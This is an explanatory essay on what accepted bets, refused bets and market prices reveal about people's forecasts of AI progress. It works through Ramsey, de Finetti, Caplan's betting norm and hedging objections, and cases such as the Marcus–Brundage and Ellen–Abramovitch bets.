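# What bets, refused bets and market positions reveal about AI forecasts

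## Why are bets taken as evidence of what someone believes about AI?

Some people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to do most paid work within a few years, others expect it to take many decades, and a fair number doubt that it will happen at all. Nobody can check a forecast for 2035 today, so people look for signs that the forecaster believes it, and often they look at money. They ask whether the person will bet on the forecast, what the person owns and owes, and what traders pay for contracts and shares whose value depends on AI. Philosophers and economists have argued over such inferences for about a century, and most of the problems with them also arise in the AI debate.

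An exchange from 2024 shows the difficulty. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, publicly guessed that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for neural networks, asked him to bet on it in an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) Marcus had offered $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not answer. Some days later, Marcus reported in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that the Wall Street Journal had asked Musk's staff and got no reply either. He added that he wouldn't take the bet in Musk's place, because the claim was almost certainly false.

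Musk's silence doesn't show whether he was bluffing, though it was taken as evidence that he was. He had said "my guess" and "probably", which could mean a probability of 55%. At even money, a $1 million bet with a 55% chance of winning is worth $100,000 on average, which one of the richest people alive has little reason to care about. Musk may also have meant something looser than Marcus's very strong reading of the forecast, under which Musk would have lost the bet if machines couldn't do a single piece of intellectual work.

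### The terms

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, whether or not they state it. Someone who carries an umbrella under a grey sky has a credence in rain but has probably never put a number on it. Forecasters in the AI debate often do give numbers. In *My AI Opinions*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where AGI means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level are called AI timelines, and "short" timelines put the event soon.

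Suppose Ana bets Ben that an AI system will pass a certain exam by 2028. She stakes $100 and Ben, her counterparty, stakes $300, so she gets odds of 3 to 1. If her credence that the system will pass is 25%, her expected gain is zero (0.25 × $300 − 0.75 × $100 = $0). That makes 25% the break-even probability for her side of the bet. If she cares only about the money, she should take the bet at any higher credence and refuse it at any lower one.

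Ana and Ben also need resolution criteria, the written rules that decide who has won. These specify, for example, which exam counts and whether the system gets internet access, and they can be long. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, proposed to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years. The page for Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his seventeen conditions, all of which must hold for him to win. Among them, American unemployment must be 18% or less on February 14, 2029, output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and no occupational category in the official statistics may have lost half its jobs.

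Manifold is a prediction market, an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, people commonly read the price as a 60% probability of the event. Manifold uses play money. Its traders gave deBoer a 60% chance of meeting all seventeen conditions.

### Belief as a betting price

The idea that odds measure belief goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, he asked what it could mean to say that someone believes a thing to degree two-thirds. He did not think that the answer lay in how strongly the person feels, since people have almost no feeling about the things they are surest of. Nobody is passionate about the floor holding. He looked at action instead, and the traditional test by action was to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person would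 accept. Ramsey thought this sound at bottom and inexact in practice, because a pound matters less to a rich man than to a poor one and because some people enjoy a wager while others hate it. He went on to build a more general method out of people's preferences among outcomes. (Philosophers have since pressed further objections to equating odds with belief, above all where the event in question changes what money is worth.)

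The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, working independently a few years later, turned the test into a definition. In his version, you name a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens, and an opponent then decides whether you must buy or sell the ticket at that price. If you think the event is 60% likely but name $80, the opponent can make you buy, and by your own estimate you have an expected loss of $20. If you name $40, the opponent can make you sell, with the same expected loss. Only a price of $60 avoids an expected loss on both sides, and de Finetti defined your probability as that price.

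Both men gave the same reason why such prices should behave like probabilities, now known as the Dutch book argument (a "book" here is a set of bets). Suppose Carla gives 60% to the claim that AGI will arrive by 2034 and also 60% to the claim that it won't. She will then pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives by 2034, and another $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both, she spends $120 and gets back $100, because exactly one ticket will pay. She loses $20 whether or not AGI arrives by 2034. If she had given 40% to each claim, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for $80 and collected $100. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit unless her two numbers add up to 100%. De Finetti proved more generally that if a person's prices can't be exploited for a sure loss, they must obey the ordinary rules of probability.

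That result is only about consistency. Carla's bookmaker couldn't guarantee a profit from someone who gives 99% to AGI arriving next year and 1% to its not arriving.

Public challenges over AI also differ from de Finetti's set-up. In his version, the believer names the price and the opponent picks the side, which forces the believer to give an exact number. In a public challenge, the challenger picks the event, the side and the odds, and the other person accepts, declines or doesn't respond. If money is the motive, accepting at even money suggests a credence above 50%, but doesn't show whether it is 51% or 99%.

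### The betting norm

A group of economists took the theory from philosophy and statistics and made it a code of conduct. In 2012 Nate Silver, who then forecast elections for the New York Times, offered to bet on his presidential forecast, and the paper's public editor thought he was wrong to do it. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2012) defended Silver in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* and went further. In the passage that appears in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, he proposes that the Times require its pundits to bet. It would stake part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choose the side at random, and tell him which side he had been on only after the election. Silver would then have no reason to root for either candidate, and Tabarrok thought he would have a strong incentive to be accurate.

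The scheme is close to de Finetti's, but a coin rather than an opponent decides whether the forecaster buys or sells, which weakens the incentive to be honest. Say Silver's true credence is 75% and the ticket pays $100. Whatever number he publishes, his average gain is zero, because he would recover as a seller anything he overpaid as a buyer. His choice affects only how much the result varies, with a standard deviation of about $43 if he publishes 75% and about $48 if he publishes 95%. A forecaster who dislikes risk therefore has some reason, though not a strong one, to publish the true figure. A false number would lose him much money on average only if an informed opponent used what they knew to pick the side.

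Bryan Caplan, another economist, defended a "Betting Norm" for everyone who comments in public in a July 2013 post on Econlib. He argued that bets are a very good way to discover "what people really think" and to work out who is right. He expected the norm to separate people who measure their words from people who exaggerate and then claim that events have vindicated them. He also published a Bettor's Oath, in which he promised not to shame opponents who lost to him, because he thought a losing bettor has more honour than someone who only talks. In a 2016 Econlib post, he credited the economist Robin Hanson with changing his mind about betting. He wrote that he had once thought people who bet were fools and now thought people who didn't were knaves. Some readers objected that a confident person may refuse to bet because they dislike risk. Others replied that such people probably own shares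 and must be willing to bet at some odds.

The norm took hold on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years. The standing advice there is that someone offered a bet should generally either accept it or revise their belief until the bet no longer looks profitable, with exceptions for cases such as doubt about whether the other side will pay. People who don't share the forum's outlook also feel pressure to bet. In the subtitle of his challenge to Alexander, DeBoer complained that betting is "the only way to get anybody to take skepticism seriously anymore".

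DeBoer treated Alexander's reply as evidence of what Alexander believed, as the norm encourages. *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with deBoer, reports that Alexander countered with a ten-year term and that deBoer took this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. If that account is right, deBoer's inference is poor. Alexander's published median for AGI is 2034, and he gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years after that. Someone with those credences would expect little of the disruption deBoer described to happen by February 2029, and would naturally ask for a longer bet.

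Advocates of betting tend to run three claims together. The first is that betting makes people think harder. This is plausible, since deBoer, for example, could not write his seventeen conditions without deciding what a "normal" economy is. The second is that betting punishes error, which is the point of Tabarrok's tax: the loser pays, and remembers. Neither claim depends on what the bettor believed, because someone who bets for publicity still has to draft terms and pay if he loses. The third claim, and the only one at issue here, is that betting reveals belief. This is much more demanding, since it requires that the belief explains the choice, rather than the publicity or a wish to hedge (to be paid if one's other interests suffer).

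A bet can easily mislead others about someone's view of AI, even when the bettor is candid. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning a three-year bet. At even money, that is a good reason to take deBoer's side, and an onlooker who saw Kling do so would take him for an AI sceptic. Kling rejects that scepticism outright, and thinks many or all of deBoer's benchmarks will be breached within six or eight years. His bet would have shown only what he expected over three years.

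### A chess bet from 1968

One of the best-known AI wagers began in August 1968 at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a friendly game, and McCarthy said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500, then worth $1,250, that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each, and others joined them later. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In a letter of February 1979, reprinted by the Chess Programming Wiki, he says that he had four opponents in all and that McCarthy, Michie and Seymour Papert paid promptly.

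McCarthy made a forecast, heard the challenge and put money down on the spot, so it is reasonable to think he meant it, even though he was wrong. It is harder to say how confident he was. If the bet was at even money, as it seems to have been, he and Michie probably gave their side more than a 50% chance and Levy gave it less. An onlooker could not have learned from the £500 stake that Levy was far more confident than that, at least by 1973, when he wrote that he would clearly win and would still win if the term ran for another ten years.

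An accepted private bet of this kind, with named people and plain terms, is the easiest commitment to interpret. Refusals and silences such as Musk's are harder. A market position is the holding of one trader: somebody on Manifold left a large standing order to bet against deBoer if the price reached 66%, which suggests that this person put his chances lower than that. A market price, like the 60% on the same page, comes out of the trades of many people and need not be the credence of any of them. (Interest rates are prices too, and economists have searched them for forecasts about AI.)

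The economist Tyler Cowen, who feared that Caplan's norm would become a tax on ideas, asked whether commentators should have to disclose their investment portfolios, since those are their "real bets". Caplan answered on Econlib that a portfolio is a bet on a narrow range of tightly bundled questions, so it reveals little about most of what its owner believes. He has nonetheless applied a similar test to people who expect AI to kill everyone. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the remaining years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. But a decision to borrow also bundles several questions, including when the end will come, what a lender will charge, and whether the borrower wants to buy anything.

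## What does accepting a bet say about a person's probability?

If someone accepts a bet in order to make money, the odds put a limit on their credence. Say a bettor risks an amount a to win an amount b if some event happens, and gives the event a probability p. The average gain is then

p × b − (1 − p) × a,

which is zero or more only if p is at least a/(a + b). That fraction is the break-even probability. The counterparty risks b to win a if the event doesn't happen, and by the same arithmetic avoids an expected loss only if their own p is at most a/(a + b). For Ana's $100 against Ben's $300 the formula gives 100/400, or 25%, which is a floor under her credence and a ceiling on his.

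A single bet therefore puts a bound on each person's probability but doesn't show what that probability is. If Ana was nearly certain, she would have accepted far worse odds, but Ben had no reason to keep offering worse odds until she refused, so an onlooker sees only the odds they agreed on.

Some bets bound a person's credence much more tightly than others. Suppose an onlooker has no idea what Ana thinks and treats every credence from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Her acceptance at 25% rules out credences below 25%, and the average of those that remain is 62.5% instead of 50%. If she had accepted a bet with a break-even probability of 91%, only credences from 91% to 100% would remain, and a guess of 95% would be off by at most five points. Ben, on the other side of that bet, could have any credence from 0 to 91%.

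### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Gary Marcus has a bet on those terms with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI for six years until October 2024. They set out ten tasks in December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Four are things one might expect of an ordinary adult, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within a few hours. Two need an expert: writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at the limit of what the most able people can do: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

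If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide.

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is 20,000/22,000, or 91%. If ordinary money were at stake and neither man cared about anything else, Brundage would have to be at least 91% sure that AI would manage eight tasks, and Marcus at most 91% sure. That upper limit reveals almost nothing about Marcus's beliefs, since even a person who thought AI 85% likely to succeed could take his side and expect a profit. The two men later added a note that the odds reflect Brundage's "strong confidence" and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them, and the arithmetic supports both points. Several readers of Marcus and Brundage thought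 Marcus had got a good deal. One asked to join his side, even if AI needed only six or seven tasks to win.

Other forecasters' estimates were far below Brundage's figure. In January 2025, 54 people on the public forecasting site Metaculus gave him a 17% chance of winning, in response to the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. At that probability, his side of the bet loses $16,260 on average. Either he was far more optimistic than they were, or he wanted something from the bet besides the money.

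The bet has more than a year to run. Even if AI can do all six of the easier tasks, Brundage needs two of the hardest four, and the evidence on those is mixed. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. This work bears on both the discovery task and the proof-conversion task, though the judges would have to decide whether Alpoge's part counts as "little or no human involvement". The same newsletter calls AI still "remarkably bad" at writing. If the judges agree and fail it on both books and screenplays, Brundage needs it to pass all eight of the other tasks.

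### A dislike of risk

The dislike of gambling that worried Ramsey turns out to matter little when someone accepts a bet, and it strengthens the inference.

Economists often describe a cautious person with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner. A loss of $20,000 then hurts more than a gain of $20,000 pleases. Give Brundage a wealth of $100,000 (an invented figure) and treat the stakes as his own money. He ends with $102,000 if he wins and $80,000 if he loses, so he should accept only if

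p × ln(102,000) + (1 − p) × ln(80,000) ≥ ln(100,000).

This gives p ≥ ln(1.25)/ln(1.275), or about 92%, compared with 91% from the simple formula. If he had $1 million, the threshold would again be 91%. The correction becomes large only when the bet could take most of what he has. If he had $25,000, he would need to be at least 95% sure.

The lower bound rises in each case because a cautious person bets only when they expect to profit by some margin. The same calculation reduces the upper bound on Marcus's credence from 91% to 90%. An observer who ignores risk aversion will therefore infer looser bounds than an acceptance supports. A taste for gambling would have the opposite effect, since a person who enjoys risk will take bets that lose money on average.

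### When the stakes go to charity

In a footnote to their terms, Brundage and Marcus both promise to make their donations whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses where the combined $22,000 goes. If Brundage wins, he will still give away $20,000, but to a charity he picks.

The effect on the 91% depends on how good Brundage thinks Marcus's charity is, and on what the two men would have done with the money otherwise. Suppose he thinks a dollar does half as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own, and both men would have given the same sums anyway. Winning then moves Marcus's $2,000 to the charity Brundage prefers, a gain he values at $1,000. Losing moves Brundage's $20,000 to Marcus's charity, a loss he values at $10,000. He has half as much to gain or lose, but the ratio is still 10 to 1, so the break-even probability is still 91%.

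If Marcus gives only because of the bet, the bound falls. Brundage then sees some good in Marcus's $2,000 even if Brundage loses, so a win is worth $2,000 to him, a loss costs him $9,000, and he breaks even at a credence of 82%. If he thought Marcus's charity was 90% as good as his own, losing would cost him only $200, and he could accept with a credence of 9%. Two people who approve of each other's charities can thus make a bet that seems to show great confidence, even if both have almost none.

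Brundage probably didn't reason this way. He and Marcus write that the bet tests views he had already stated, and his account of his confidence is probably better evidence than the $20,000. But someone who knew only the odds couldn't rule out that reasoning.

### Attention, status and fun

Marcus and Brundage say they made the bet to contribute to public discussion, not for financial gain. This is easy to believe, because even if Brundage were certain he would win, he could expect only $2,000 for charity after three years.

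The formula can account for such motives. Let g be the dollar value to someone of making the bet, win or lose. The break-even probability then drops from a/(a + b) to (a − g)/(a + b). If the attention was worth $2,000 to Brundage, he needed to be only 82% sure, and if it was worth $5,000, only 68%. It would have to be worth $16,260 to lower his break-even probability to 17%, the probability given by the Metaculus forecasters.

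The odds of the bet are evidence that Brundage wasn't only seeking attention. Marcus had offered Musk a $1 million bet that same year and would surely have accepted even odds from Brundage. Brundage could therefore have made a public bet by risking $2,000, but he chose to risk ten times as much. Longer odds do advertise confidence better, but most people who risk that much money to look confident are at least somewhat confident.

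A forecaster who bets in public also stakes his reputation, which can matter more to him than the money. If being proved right were worth $50,000 to Brundage and being proved wrong cost him $50,000, he would in effect be risking $70,000 to win $52,000, and his break-even probability would be 57%. Large reputational stakes of equal size move the break-even probability towards 50%, whatever the written odds. Only the reputation that depends on the bet should count, though, and Brundage had already published his views, some of which people would have remembered anyway. Someone who bets privately and keeps the bet secret until it is over has no publicity and little status to gain, so the written odds are a better guide to their break-even probability.

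When the sums are small, these motives can outweigh everything else. Suppose two friends bet $10 at even money on whether a new model will top some ranking, and each would pay $4 for the fun of having a bet on. The one betting that it will can accept with a credence as low as 30%, and the one betting that it won't can accept with a credence as high as 70%. Both may think the chance is 50%, in which case the bet doesn't even show that they disagree. Whether a sum is small also depends on the bettor. Dan Carroll, a reader of Caplan's blog, pointed out in 2013 that a $100 bet shows little about Mitt Romney and rather more about a starving PhD student.

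Freddie deBoer was open about wanting a hearing when he challenged Scott Alexander to a $5,000 bet on AI. He offered the bet even though his post opens by refusing to take any prediction about AI seriously in place of evidence of what AI does now. If the bet was at even money and the attention was worth $1,000 to him, he could have offered it while believing he had only a 40% chance of winning. Nothing in his writing suggests he was that doubtful, but the offer alone doesn't rule it out.

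Some people bet to help a cause. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the bettor explains that he had come to prefer animal welfare to the prevention of human extinction, and looked for someone very worried about AI to bet with so that he could give more to animals. He also thought Colbourn's fears much exaggerated, so belief and cause pointed the same way, as they often do. (Bets that can pay only if humanity survives have difficulties of their own.)

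### Smith's two pizza bets

The economist Noah Smith raised a different objection in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). He had some sympathy with Caplan's demand for bets, because he thought people claim to know much more about macroeconomics than they do. But he said that people who infer beliefs from bets make a mistake that introductory finance courses spend months correcting. They treat a bet as an isolated asset with its own risk and return, when its value to the owner depends on how it combines with everything else they own. Smith wrote that you would have to look at his entire financial portfolio to find out what he really believed about inflation.

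He had a neat example from his own life. In July 2012 he made a bet with Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, over whether inflation would rise above 5% within three years. According to DeLong (2014), in *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*, DeLong would owe Smith a dinner at Zachary's Pizza plus 49 times the cost of that dinner if it did. Smith then gave the commentator Patrick Chovanec odds of 25 to 1 on the same question, this time betting that inflation would stay low. Rice (2015), in *Betting odds*, works through the payoffs, with the cost of one dinner as the unit:

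| | Bet with DeLong | Bet with Chovanec | Smith's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation goes above 5% | +50 | −25 | +25 |
| Inflation stays below 5% | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Together, Smith's two bets would pay him either 25 dinners or nothing, so they were worth taking whatever probability he gave high inflation. Someone who knew only of the first bet would wrongly conclude that he gave it a probability of at least 1/51, or about 2%. Someone who knew only of the second would wrongly conclude that he gave it at most 1/26, or about 4%. Someone who knew of both might combine these bounds and conclude that his probability lay between 2% and 4%, which would also be wrong.

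Real hedges often leave some outcomes uncovered. Under the terms in DeLong's text, he owed nothing if unemployment had averaged below 6% over the same year, a condition the simple version omits. Unless Chovanec's terms contained the same exception, Smith would have lost 26 dinners in a boom with high inflation.

The example proves slightly less than it seems to. If Smith had cared only about his average winnings, the second bet would still have been informative, because the averages from the two bets add up. Suppose he gave high inflation a 10% chance. The bet with DeLong was then worth 4.1 dinners on average, and adding the bet with Chovanec cut this to 2.5. He would have added it only if he valued the guarantee, or the joke, at more than 1.6 dinners, which he may well have done. DeLong and Chovanec had no such arrangement that anyone knows of, so the usual bounds apply to them, at most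 2% for DeLong and at least 4% for Chovanec. Smith got a free chance of 25 dinners because their opinions differed.

A hedge can loosen a bound on someone's probability far more than risk aversion does by itself. Suppose an engineer with logarithmic utility will be worth $200,000 if the AI business thrives and $50,000 if it crashes, because her job and her shares both depend on it. Someone offers her a bet that costs $5,000 if there is no crash and pays $25,000 if there is one. The simple break-even probability is 17%. If her wealth were $200,000 in either case, she would need a probability of about 18% to accept. But because the bet pays when she is poorer, she should accept at any probability above 6%. An onlooker who didn't realize she was buying insurance would think she was pessimistic about AI companies.

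A bettor's other holdings could also raise the lower bound on her probability. If she owns shares in AI companies and bets on fast AI progress, she wins the bet when her shares have done well and loses it when they have done badly. This makes the bet riskier for her than for most people, so by accepting it she shows more confidence than the odds require.

People can bet to hedge against disappointment as well as poverty. In a LessWrong thread with the same title as Smith's post, a commenter recalled that Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes after spending years studying them. If they existed, he would be too proud of his work to mind losing, and if they didn't, he would at least have won the bet. Anyone who inferred his credence from the bet would have wrongly concluded that he doubted black holes existed. Another commenter generalized that a bet shows only that the bettor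 expects to be better off for making it, which depends only partly on the probability they assign.

### Caplan's reply

In a reply on Econlib in the summer of 2013, Bryan Caplan argued that portfolios reveal little about their owners' beliefs. He pointed out that nobody, including Smith and Tyler Cowen, can infer even a stranger's financial opinions from the stranger's investments. Most people also leave their investments alone for years, and Nobel prize-winning economists admit to using simple rules of thumb. According to Caplan, Cowen's financial strategy never varies, even though he changes his mind a hundred times a day.

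Caplan explained this by mental accounting, the habit of treating one's money and decisions as separate from each other. People may think a little about inflation when they choose a pension fund, but they think about hardly anything else when they bet on it. He concluded that the way to find out what someone believes about a question is to press them to bet on it. He conceded that Smith's theory probably works tolerably well for sophisticated investors and clever arbitrageurs.

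Alex Tabarrok supported Caplan with an argument that doesn't depend on psychology. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he agreed that Smith's pair of bets revealed nothing, but denied that such pairs are common. Canceling a bet requires a second bet on the same event, and for most events nobody offers one. Tabarrok had once bet Caplan on how a certain expert would answer a question, and neither of them could have hedged that bet in a market. In Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets*, Caplan combined the two arguments and concluded that bets are good evidence under standard economic assumptions, and better evidence once you allow for how people really think.

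Cowen, who shares the Marginal Revolution blog with Tabarrok, disagreed. Caplan's best-known theory is that people become more rational as their private stakes rise, and Cowen thought Caplan contradicted it by treating tiny bets as the truest sign of belief. Cowen also argued that people who rarely adjust their portfolios are nearly indifferent among a wide range of them. A small bet leaves them inside that range, so they can make it to express themselves. He compared such bets to loyalty to a sports team and thought the reward was mostly pride.

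These economists disagree less than the tone of their exchanges suggests. Eli Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, noted that everyone accepted Smith's point that a clever hedger can make a bet that doesn't show what they think. In another Econlib post, Caplan himself says that isolated bets don't prove anything and only shift the balance of evidence. The economists still disagree about how often people bet for reasons other than belief, and none of them had counted.

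For bets about AI, the answer probably depends on the event. Nobody can easily offset a wager on Oscar-calibre screenplays, so Tabarrok's argument covers most of what Marcus and Brundage are betting on. Bets on revenues, share prices and jobs are different because many people have a salary or savings that depend on AI companies, and a bet on those companies' fortunes can offset that risk whether or not the bettor intends it. Caplan's exception for sophisticated investors may also apply often here, since many people who bet on AI in public have read a lot of finance and decision theory. Cowen's point about pride applies to both kinds of bet.

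### A bet on an AI crash

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who wants to restrict AI companies, offered a one-year bet on the Effective Altruism Forum. He would pay $3,125 if there was no AI market crash and receive $25,000 if there was one. He said the odds were 1 to 7 and implied a 12.5% chance of a crash, but the sums he wrote down give odds of 1 to 8 and a break-even probability of 11%. He said he expected to profit and would give the $25,000 to organisers who could act fast against the weakened companies. He wrote that people should bet with him if they were very confident of winning or if they "just want to hedge the community against the possibility of a crash".

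A reader asked Ellen why he offered such poor odds if he thought a crash was likely. He replied, "Frankly, because I'd want to profit from it". Elsewhere he had guessed at a 40% chance of a crash that year, but he had not set precise criteria for a crash and said he would lower the figure once he had. At 40%, his side of the offer was worth $8,125 on average.

Marcus Abramovitch accepted his offer, commenting "I think you're wrong". They agreed that Ellen would stake $5,000 against Abramovitch's $25,000, and that the bet would run to the end of 2026. Ellen wins if two of these three things happen: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 comes in below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's comes in below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in some quarter. The break-even probability is 5,000/30,000, or 17%. Ellen should put his chance of winning above that, and Abramovitch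 should put it below.

Smith would want to know what else each man stood to gain or lose in a crash, which is a fair question about Ellen. Ellen wanted the money for when AI companies were weak, because he thought it would help his cause most then. A dollar was therefore worth more to him in a crash than without one, and he could sensibly have accepted the bet with a credence below 17%. His remark about hedging the community applies to the person on the other side. Somebody who also wanted those organisers to have money in a crash would not count the $25,000 as a total loss. If that person valued each dollar the organisers received at 50 cents, their effective loss in a crash would be $12,500, and they could take Abramovitch's side while thinking a crash as much as 29% likely.

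Abramovitch gave no sign of thinking that way. He said Ellen was wrong and bet on it, which is how Caplan expects normal people to behave. His acceptance is decent evidence that he thought the probability of a crash, as they defined it, was below 17%. Caplan's view also fits Ellen fairly well, since she thought a crash was much more likely than the odds required and her bet sincerely expressed that belief.

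But neither theory explains why the odds in Ellen's first offer were so far from his credence. He was asking for a good price, though some readers took the 12.5% as his forecast and decided that he must be optimistic about AI companies. A person who thinks a crash 40% likely and can find someone to bet at 11% has no reason to offer more, just as someone selling a house doesn't name the lowest sum they would accept. But Ellen needed Abramovitch to agree, so the final terms were worse for him than the first ones. Even if neither man had had anything to hedge or any cause to support, the odds would have been negotiated, and an onlooker could have learned from them only that one man's credence was above 17% and the other's below.

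Ellen now looks almost certain to lose. Zvi reports in *AI #190* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is 42 times the annual figure in the bet. To win, Ellen would need revenue to collapse at both OpenAI and Nvidia before the end of December.

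## What does refusing a bet say?

Remmelt Ellen's first offer was a good bet for anyone who put the chance of an AI crash below 11%. Someone who cared only about the money and turned it down must have put the chance at 11% or higher. We can't infer much more from the refusal, because they might have thought a crash unlikely, at 12%, or expected one as strongly as Ellen did.

Refusing to bet on an event puts an upper bound on a person's credence in it and, like accepting, is most informative at lopsided odds. Suppose someone offers a forecaster a bet that pays $10,000 if AGI arrives by 2034 and loses $100 if it doesn't. The break-even probability is about 1%, so a forecaster who refuses either thinks AGI by 2034 is close to impossible or has a reason unrelated to AI. Refusing the same bet at even money is compatible with any credence up to 50%, and with quite a few above it, because most people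 want some margin before they'll bet.

### The no-bet range

De Finetti made his bettor name one price and then buy or sell at it. People who are free to walk away may do neither. If someone shows Ana a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2034, she might buy at $20 or less, sell at $40 or more, and do nothing at any price in between. Her no-bet range is 20% to 40%. At $30 she will refuse both to buy and to sell. Someone who sees only her refusal to buy will think she considers AGI by 2034 less than 30% likely, and someone who sees only her refusal to sell will think she considers it more than 30% likely.

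The statistician Peter Walley built a theory of probability around this behaviour in a 1991 book. He kept de Finetti's link between belief and betting but dropped the demand for a single price. In his theory, a person has a lower probability, which is the most they would pay for the ticket, and an upper probability, which is the least they would sell it for. The less evidence they have, the further apart the two may be. For a coin toss, the two prices should nearly meet at $50, while for AGI by 2034 a gap of $20 or even $50 could be reasonable. Ana may have no exact number between the two, so she needn't be hiding one.

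No bookmaker can use this to guarantee that she loses money. Since she would sell the AGI ticket for $40, she would also pay up to $60 for a ticket worth $100 if AGI doesn't arrive by 2034. If a bookmaker sells her both tickets at the highest prices she'll accept, she pays $80 and is sure to get back $100. Carla, who gave both outcomes a 60% chance, paid $120 for the same pair and lost $20.

An exact credence and a bit of bother can produce the same range. If Ana gives AGI by 2034 exactly 30%, but would want $10 for the trouble of arranging a bet, she will again buy only at $20 or less and sell only at $40 or more. One way to tell the two cases apart is to raise the stakes. With a ticket that pays $1,000, the $10 of trouble shrinks her range to between 29% and 31%, whereas ignorance about AI would leave it at 20% to 40%. (At much larger stakes the range would widen again, because she couldn't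 afford to lose.)

### Why would anyone offer this?

Ana may also refuse a bet that looks good by her own forecast because of who is offering it. Suppose she thinks a company's next AI model has a 40% chance of passing an exam in June, and a stranger offers her a $30 ticket that pays $100 if it does. By her forecast, buying the ticket would gain her $10 on average. But she also thinks there's a 50% chance that the stranger works for the company and has seen the results.

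In 100 such cases, the model passes 40 times and fails 60 times. A stranger who knows nothing always offers her the ticket, while an insider offers it only when the model is going to fail. She gets an offer in all 60 failures, but only in the 20 passes where the seller is a stranger. Only 20 of the 80 offered tickets pay, so a ticket is worth $25 and she should refuse it at $30.

This is adverse selection, the risk that people willing to bet against you know more than you do. Ana's 40% forecast was sincere, but she lowered it to 25% because of the offer. An onlooker who compared her published forecast with her refusal would wrongly accuse her of bluffing.

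If she knew the stranger was an insider, she would refuse at any price, because he would sell her only worthless tickets. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general result of this kind in 1982, the no-trade theorem. It covers people who began with the same beliefs, already hold the assets that suit them, and have since learned different things in private. If they all reason correctly and all know that they do, private information can't give them a reason to trade, because one person's willingness to trade is evidence that the trade is bad for the other. Robert Aumann had shown in 1976 that two such people can't assign different probabilities to an event once those probabilities are common knowledge (both know them, both know that they both know them, and so on).

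Taken literally, these theorems rule out nearly every bet about AI made for money. Marcus and Brundage knew that they disagreed and bet anyway, presumably because they had started with different ideas about how far neural networks could go, which violates the theorems' first assumption. Adverse selection is still a reasonable worry, though more for some bets than others. An employee of an AI company may well know whether a model will be released next month, but nobody has inside information about the American economy of 2036. In a long bet, the challenger's advantage is more likely to come from the terms, which the challenger usually wrote.

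### Scott Sumner's reasons

In a December 2024 post on Econlib, where Caplan had promoted the Betting Norm, the economist Scott Sumner defended people who refuse to bet. He grants that Caplan has won almost all of his several dozen bets, often against people with foolish positions. But he says the taunting of people who decline reminds him of eight-year-olds who dare a boy to pull a girl's ponytail and call him afraid when he won't.

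Before the 2024 election, Sumner had blogged that Donald Trump had a 75% chance of winning and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. The betting markets, as he recalls them, were at 60% to 65% and 25% to 30%. Even at the worst of those prices, he could expect to gain about $15 on every $100 he bet on Trump's victory and about $67 on every $100 he bet on the popular vote. Trump won both. Sumner had bet nothing, because a small win wasn't worth the hassle of working out how the markets operate and opening an account. (When someone tells him a thing is easy to do on a computer, he says, he finds it hard about 90% of the time.)

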